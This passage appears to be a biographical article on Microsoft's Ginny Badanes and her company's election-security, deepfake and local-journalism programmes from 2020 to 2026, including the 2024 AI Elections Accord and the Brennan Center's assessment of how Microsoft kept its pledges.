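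ElectionGuard still appears to be at the trial stage in the United States. The February 2021 federal standard accepts this kind of cryptographic checking, but certification is slow for all voting systems. According to the EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of VVSG 2.0 Certified Voting Systems* (2026), only two had met the standard more than five years later. After federal approval, states still have to certify a system themselves, buy it and train their staff.

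### Local news and information literacy

The other large part of Badanes's job was what Microsoft calls the information ecosystem. In her first post as head of the team, a January 2023 piece on information literacy, she argued that people need tools to find and share reliable information. The team worked on this with outside groups such as the News Literacy Project and NewsGuard, which rates the trustworthiness of news sites. The team's newsroom projects are better documented than its literacy work.

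Microsoft's *New steps to preserve and protect journalism and local newsrooms* (2020) announced pilots in Fresno, California; Yakima, Washington; Jackson and the Mississippi Delta; and El Paso and neighbouring Ciudad Juárez, Mexico. Northeast Wisconsin joined by June 2021. In each place, Microsoft funded community foundations, which brought newsrooms together and looked for other donors. Microsoft also provided software, training and distribution through its own news service.

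Newsrooms that had competed began to share stories. In El Paso they published a two-week bilingual series on the pandemic, and in Wisconsin they also raised money together. The Yakima Herald-Republic used data tools for *The Vanished*, a series on missing and murdered Indigenous women. The work in Yakima also showed that sharing achieves less when a community has few newsrooms left.

The legal help began as a partnership with the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Volunteer lawyers checked articles before publication, helped reporters obtain public records and defended them against subpoenas (legal orders to hand over information). The editor of Open Vallejo, a small investigative newsroom in California, said that nearly every article it published required a legal review. By June 2021 the programme, later called ProJourn, had more than 80 volunteers from Microsoft and the firm. The Reporters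 Committee for Freedom of the Press had joined, and the Knight Foundation had granted $245,000.

In her post of 23 August 2023, *From tipping point to turning point*, Badanes introduced a guidebook based on this work and pointed newsrooms to a new website of tools and resources. The guidebook, Microsoft's *Transforming Local Journalism* (2023), is mainly advice on matters such as working with foundations, finding new income and using technology. Its descriptions of the five pilots are enthusiastic, but they do not include figures for readers, revenue or jobs before and after. The measured results come from two other projects that Microsoft supported:

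- In Louisiana, one reporter on a new rural desk covered 22 of the state's 64 parishes in the first year. The stories reached 439,000 readers, 256,000 of them in the state.
- Five rural newsrooms took on reporters through Report for America, a national service programme. Each raised an average of more than $40,000 in extra donations.

These figures suggest that people will read and pay for rural reporting when someone provides it, but they do not show that the newsrooms could manage without grants. The Louisiana team expected subscriptions and local advertising to make it self-supporting only eventually.

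Critics pointed to Microsoft's own part in the news business, which includes the web portal MSN. When the initiative began, OnMSFT noted that the company was moving to AI-powered editors on its own news service. The Courier-Herald column *Microsoft backs Washington’s expanding news fellowship*, about a later Microsoft grant, argued that free online news had badly hurt newspapers while bringing a windfall to the companies that built web portals.

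Badanes accepted part of this criticism. She told CIPE that technology had played a role in disrupting local news but could also be part of the solution. Microsoft wrote in its guidebook that it had generated $1.5 billion for its publishing partners over eight years, but conceded that the publishers were still struggling. Split evenly among 1,200 publishers, that would be about $156,000 a year each, and small local papers presumably got far less.

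The five pilots wound down, according to Editor & Publisher's *Microsoft Democracy Forward program manager on saving local news, media viability*. By then Microsoft was also backing the Media Viability Accelerator, a project with the US Agency for International Development and the nonprofit Internews, intended mainly for news organisations outside the United States.

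## Election work since 2023 and her present role

On 7 November 2023, Microsoft announced five steps to protect the elections of the coming year. More than two billion people would have the chance to vote in national elections over the next 14 months, wrote Smith and Hutson (2023), in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*, and authoritarian governments might try to interfere, using AI alongside older methods. Four of the steps were services:

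- Campaigns would get Content Credentials as a Service, a tool for marking photos and videos as their own.
- They would also get advice on AI and security from a new Campaign Success Team.
- Election offices would get an Election Communications Hub, through which they could reach Microsoft's security and support staff in the days and weeks before a vote.
- Voters who searched on Bing would see official election information, with help from groups such as the National Association of State Election Directors. Microsoft would also publish regular reports on foreign influence operations.

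Microsoft's remaining step was to support laws against election deepfakes, starting with the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The bill, from two Democratic and two Republican senators, would ban political ads that use AI to depict federal candidates in a materially deceptive way. Smith was still asking Congress to pass it ten months later.

Other parts of the company handled most of this work. Azure engineers built the credentials tool, the Campaign Success Team was part of Microsoft Philanthropies, and the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center wrote the reports on foreign influence. The Campaign Success Team was also meant to promote AccountGuard and Microsoft 365 for Campaigns, which Badanes had presented to Congress in 2019. Smith and Hutson did not mention Democracy Forward.

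Judging by other documents, her team seems to have dealt mainly with officials, parties and voters, while engineers and analysts elsewhere built the tools and tracked the hackers. The day after the announcement, Masterson (2023), Democracy Forward's director of information integrity, submitted a statement to a Senate forum on AI and elections. In *Securing US Elections from Nation-State Adversaries*, written testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Smith (2024) credited the team with joining tabletop exercises, in which US election officials rehearse for a cyberattack. Badanes announced the company's work at the 2024 party conventions.

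### The 2024 tech accord

Microsoft made further promises on 16 February 2024, when technology companies announced a voluntary accord on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They announced it at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and defence leaders. The conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* lists 27 names, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, as well as GitHub and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns.

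The accord contained eight pledges. Microsoft had already promised some of what they covered, such as tools for showing where a picture came from. Under the accord, companies also pledged to assess whether their AI models could produce deceptive election content, to detect and deal with such content on their services, and to tell the public what they had done. The accord set no penalty for companies that did none of this and gave no outside body the right to check.

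### Training at the party conventions

In *Combatting AI deepfakes*, a Microsoft post dated 5 July 2024, Badanes said the company would attend both parties' national conventions that summer to give their candidates information and technical training. It would not endorse anyone. She had been the Republican adviser on Microsoft's campaign technology team in 2016, but now she spoke for its work with both parties. Microsoft had already done similar work earlier in 2024 in Taiwan, India, the European Union, Britain and France.

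The company held its sessions at both conventions, according to Smith, and trained the two parties' state chairs. The training covered the risks of deceptive AI and how campaigns could talk to voters about them.

The main tool Microsoft offered was Content Credentials, which it opened to US and EU campaigns as a pilot in April 2024. Election authorities and some news organisations could use it too. A campaign that photographs its candidate at a rally, for example, can use the tool, or a phone app that Microsoft developed with the firm Truepic, to attach a digitally signed record of who made the picture, when and how. Anyone who sees the photo with its record can click on a small pin to read it. The record also shows whether anyone has altered the picture since.

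This helps a campaign prove that a picture is its own. It is much less useful against a fake that someone else made from scratch, because the fake will have no record, and most genuine pictures have none either.

Microsoft opened a reporting website for those cases in February 2024. Candidates in national or federal elections could use it at any hour to report deceptive AI images, recordings or videos on the company's consumer services. The site did not cover platforms such as Facebook and X, where Americans see much of their online political content. Candidates would have had to report deepfakes on those platforms to the companies themselves.

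The convention post also introduced a public campaign called "Check, Re-Check and Vote", which urged voters to verify the source of what they saw and pointed them to official election information. An online quiz let people test whether they could tell real pictures from AI-generated ones.

### The evidence on results

Smith told the Senate committee that by 18 September 2024, Microsoft had held more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries for over 4,700 people. AccountGuard covered more than 5.4 million mailboxes. Since 2018, the company had also helped over half of US states review their election computer systems.

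These are useful measures of effort, but Smith did not say how many deepfakes candidates had reported, how many Microsoft had removed or how many campaigns had used the credentials tool. Those figures would have been better evidence of whether the new services worked.

The figures for public education are less certain. Smith testified that Microsoft's campaigns outside the United States had reached more than 350 million people and led to almost three million "engagements". But according to scores published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, a progress update for the accord's website gave the 350 million as impressions, which count a person again each time they are shown an advertisement. Whether the figure counts people or impressions, fewer than one in 100 led to an engagement. The US campaign, which had just begun, had reached six million people and led to 30,000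 engagements, or about half a percent.

How much harm there was to prevent is also unclear. Smith said AI had so far been less effective in election interference than many had feared. Some of the most widely seen fakes described in the testimony were staged videos from a Russian group. One, which appeared to show Kamala Harris supporters assaulting a Donald Trump supporter, received at least five million impressions. Training people to spot AI-generated images would do little to help them recognize a staged video, although the advice to check the source still applied.

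Senator Mark Warner, then chairman of the Intelligence Committee, wrote to the accord's signatories in May 2024 about whether they had kept their promises, and 20 companies replied, including Microsoft. In August, in his office's statement *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024), he complained of "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how companies enforced their policies. He was also disappointed that few of them gave users a clear way to report impersonation. The statement did not single out Microsoft, whose site for candidates at least partly addressed his criticisms.

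The fullest review is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published on 13 February 2025, three days before the accord's first anniversary. Its reviewers compared three sets of reports from each company with the eight pledges: the replies to Warner, the updates on the accord's website and answers to the centre's own request in December 2024. Microsoft was one of only six companies to respond all three times. The centre rated it as follows:

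| Pledge | Rating | Basis for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Develop technology to show where content came from | Met | Content credentials in most of its platforms |
| Assess AI models for election risks | Not met | No mention of risk evaluations for existing models |
| Detect deceptive AI election content | Met | Detection models and the reporting site for candidates |
| Respond to that content | Met | The reply to Warner; the two later reports did not cover its policy |
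| Work with other companies | Met | Grants to industry bodies and partnerships on detection |
| Be open with the public | Partly met | No reports on the content it had removed |
| Work with civil society and experts | Met | Training for journalists, fact-checkers and political parties |
| Educate the public | Met | Training sessions, grants and public campaigns |

Microsoft had answered the centre by email before the review appeared. It cited training on deepfakes for many major political parties, a campaign for older adults and a grant to WITNESS, a human rights group that trains journalists and fact-checkers. It also reported that Arizona's secretary of state could now put content credentials on official images. The email did not fill the two gaps in the table.

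Microsoft's score of six pledges out of eight is good, though OpenAI got all eight. But the ratings are generous by design, because the centre took each company's best result for each pledge from the three reports. Microsoft's update for the accord's website, taken alone, would have met only four. More importantly, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers assumed companies' statements were true and did not check them against other sources. The review therefore shows that Microsoft reported more than most signatories did, but not whether its measures worked.

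The two gaps were in testing Microsoft's AI models and disclosing what the company had removed from its services. Neither task was clearly the job of Badanes's team. The training and public education the team was involved in rated well, at least for effort.

The accord applied only to the 2024 elections. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, called the accord's commitments an admirable start but criticised their lack of concrete benchmarks. In June 2026, Verified Voting, a nonprofit that works on election technology, asked companies in its *Open Letter re AI Elections* to commit to the accord for future elections and to publish regular transparency reports.

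### From Democracy Forward to Tech for Society

Badanes still led Democracy Forward in July 2024, and Smith was still using the team's name that September. By 15 September 2026, Microsoft was publishing her work under a new job title, General Manager, Tech for Society. Microsoft does not seem to have announced the change. The Aspen Security Forum says she "previously led" Democracy Forward.

Her old team's work has moved into the new group, which works in four areas. Microsoft's *Tech for Society*, the group's web page, includes stories on the November 2023 commitments, the handover of ElectionGuard and the expansion of AccountGuard in Africa.

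Tech for Society works with the Lenfest Institute, which supports local news, to help newsrooms adopt new technology and find business models that pay. It supports free courses at the City University of New York's journalism school that teach editors about generative AI. It also backs Nota, a company that makes newsletter and social media tools for publishers. The local pilots of 2020 began with community foundations and shared reporting, but much of the work now consists of helping journalists use AI.

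Elections and societal resilience is the closest successor to Democracy Forward. It covers security for election offices, campaigns and the companies that supply them, along with voter registration and information literacy.

The group's work on justice and community safety includes helping justice organisations use AI, training them, and supporting expert panels that advise leaders in justice, public safety and security. Goodwill of Greater Washington's biography of Badanes lists support for law enforcement among her responsibilities.

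The group's work on responsible business practices covers Microsoft's own conduct. The group sets standards and carries out human rights due diligence, which means finding out where the company's business might harm people, dealing with the harm and helping those affected obtain a remedy.

Justice and responsible business practices appear to be new areas of work for her, since her earlier biographies describe Democracy Forward's work as covering elections, campaigns, civil society groups and news. For most of her career she has helped customers and other outside groups use technology or protect themselves, but human rights due diligence can require telling colleagues that a product or contract is a problem.

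One part of Badanes's group encourages police and courts to adopt AI, and another examines whether Microsoft's business harms people's rights. Having one manager for both may bring human rights concerns into the justice work early, but it also leaves her to judge her own projects. In its description of the group, Microsoft does not explain how it handles such conflicts.

It is not clear who she reports to now. In 2024 her team was in Hutson's Technology and Corporate Responsibility organisation. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Tech Moves* on 3 September that Microsoft had promoted Jenny Lay-Flurrie to corporate vice president of Trusted Technology. The title suggests some overlap with Hutson's field, but does not show that Lay-Flurrie replaced Hutson or that Tech for Society is part of the same organisation.

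### The 2026 midterm elections

On 15 September 2026, seven weeks before the US midterm elections, Badanes published the post *2026 midterm elections: Helping voters navigate election information in the age of AI*. A feature Microsoft (2026) published the day before describes the group's preparations and the colleagues running them.

The main project was a new version of the 2024 public campaign, now written "Check. Recheck. Vote." The 2024 campaign had warned voters about deepfakes, while the new version dealt with the use of chatbots and AI-generated search summaries to learn about an election. Lisa Reppell, who leads the information literacy work, said the team was responding to a change in how people look for this information.

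The advice is that a voter who asks a chatbot for the postal ballot deadline, for example, should open the sources behind the answer, compare them with other credible ones, and rely on official information when she votes. Reppell added that AI can clarify information but should not tell people who to vote for.

An independent test soon showed why such advice was needed. Innovating for the Public Good, a US research group, commissioned an analysis of 151,872 answers that seven AI services, including Microsoft's Copilot, gave to common voter questions about 63 closely fought races. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the services gave voters some inaccurate and outdated information about voting and candidates. Accuracy varied considerably between services, and there were significant gaps between answers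 in English and in Spanish.

These findings support the campaign's advice but also show its limits. Checking three sources takes time, and many people use a chatbot to avoid doing that. Microsoft can also make Copilot's answers more accurate, which would help even voters who never see the campaign.

The other main figure in the feature, Dave Leichtman, the senior director for global elections, encouraged voters to make a plan that covered deadlines and the documents they would need. Thousands of Microsoft employees organise for National Voter Registration Day each year, and others volunteer with groups such as the League of Women Voters. The company's voter registration work grew from 2019 onward and is now part of the same programme as its election security work.

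Two other projects were aimed beyond the midterms. Tech for Society approached Minecraft Education, the classroom version of Microsoft's building game, about working with iCivics, a civic education nonprofit. This led to Village Square, a game in which pupils balance the competing needs of a community and make decisions together. Microsoft also worked with the International Foundation for Electoral Systems on Election PATHS, a database of voting technologies and their accessibility features. Election officials can use it to compare equipment before buying it, for example to see which machines suit blind voters.

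### Boards and recognition

Badanes is on the board of Goodwill of Greater Washington, a charity. In 2024 the Aspen Ideas Festival also listed her as a board member of All In Together, which encourages women to take part in politics, and as an adviser to Duke University's Women's Impact Network. Washingtonian magazine has included her in its "Most Influential People" list every year since 2021, at first for national security and defence, according to the Online News Association.
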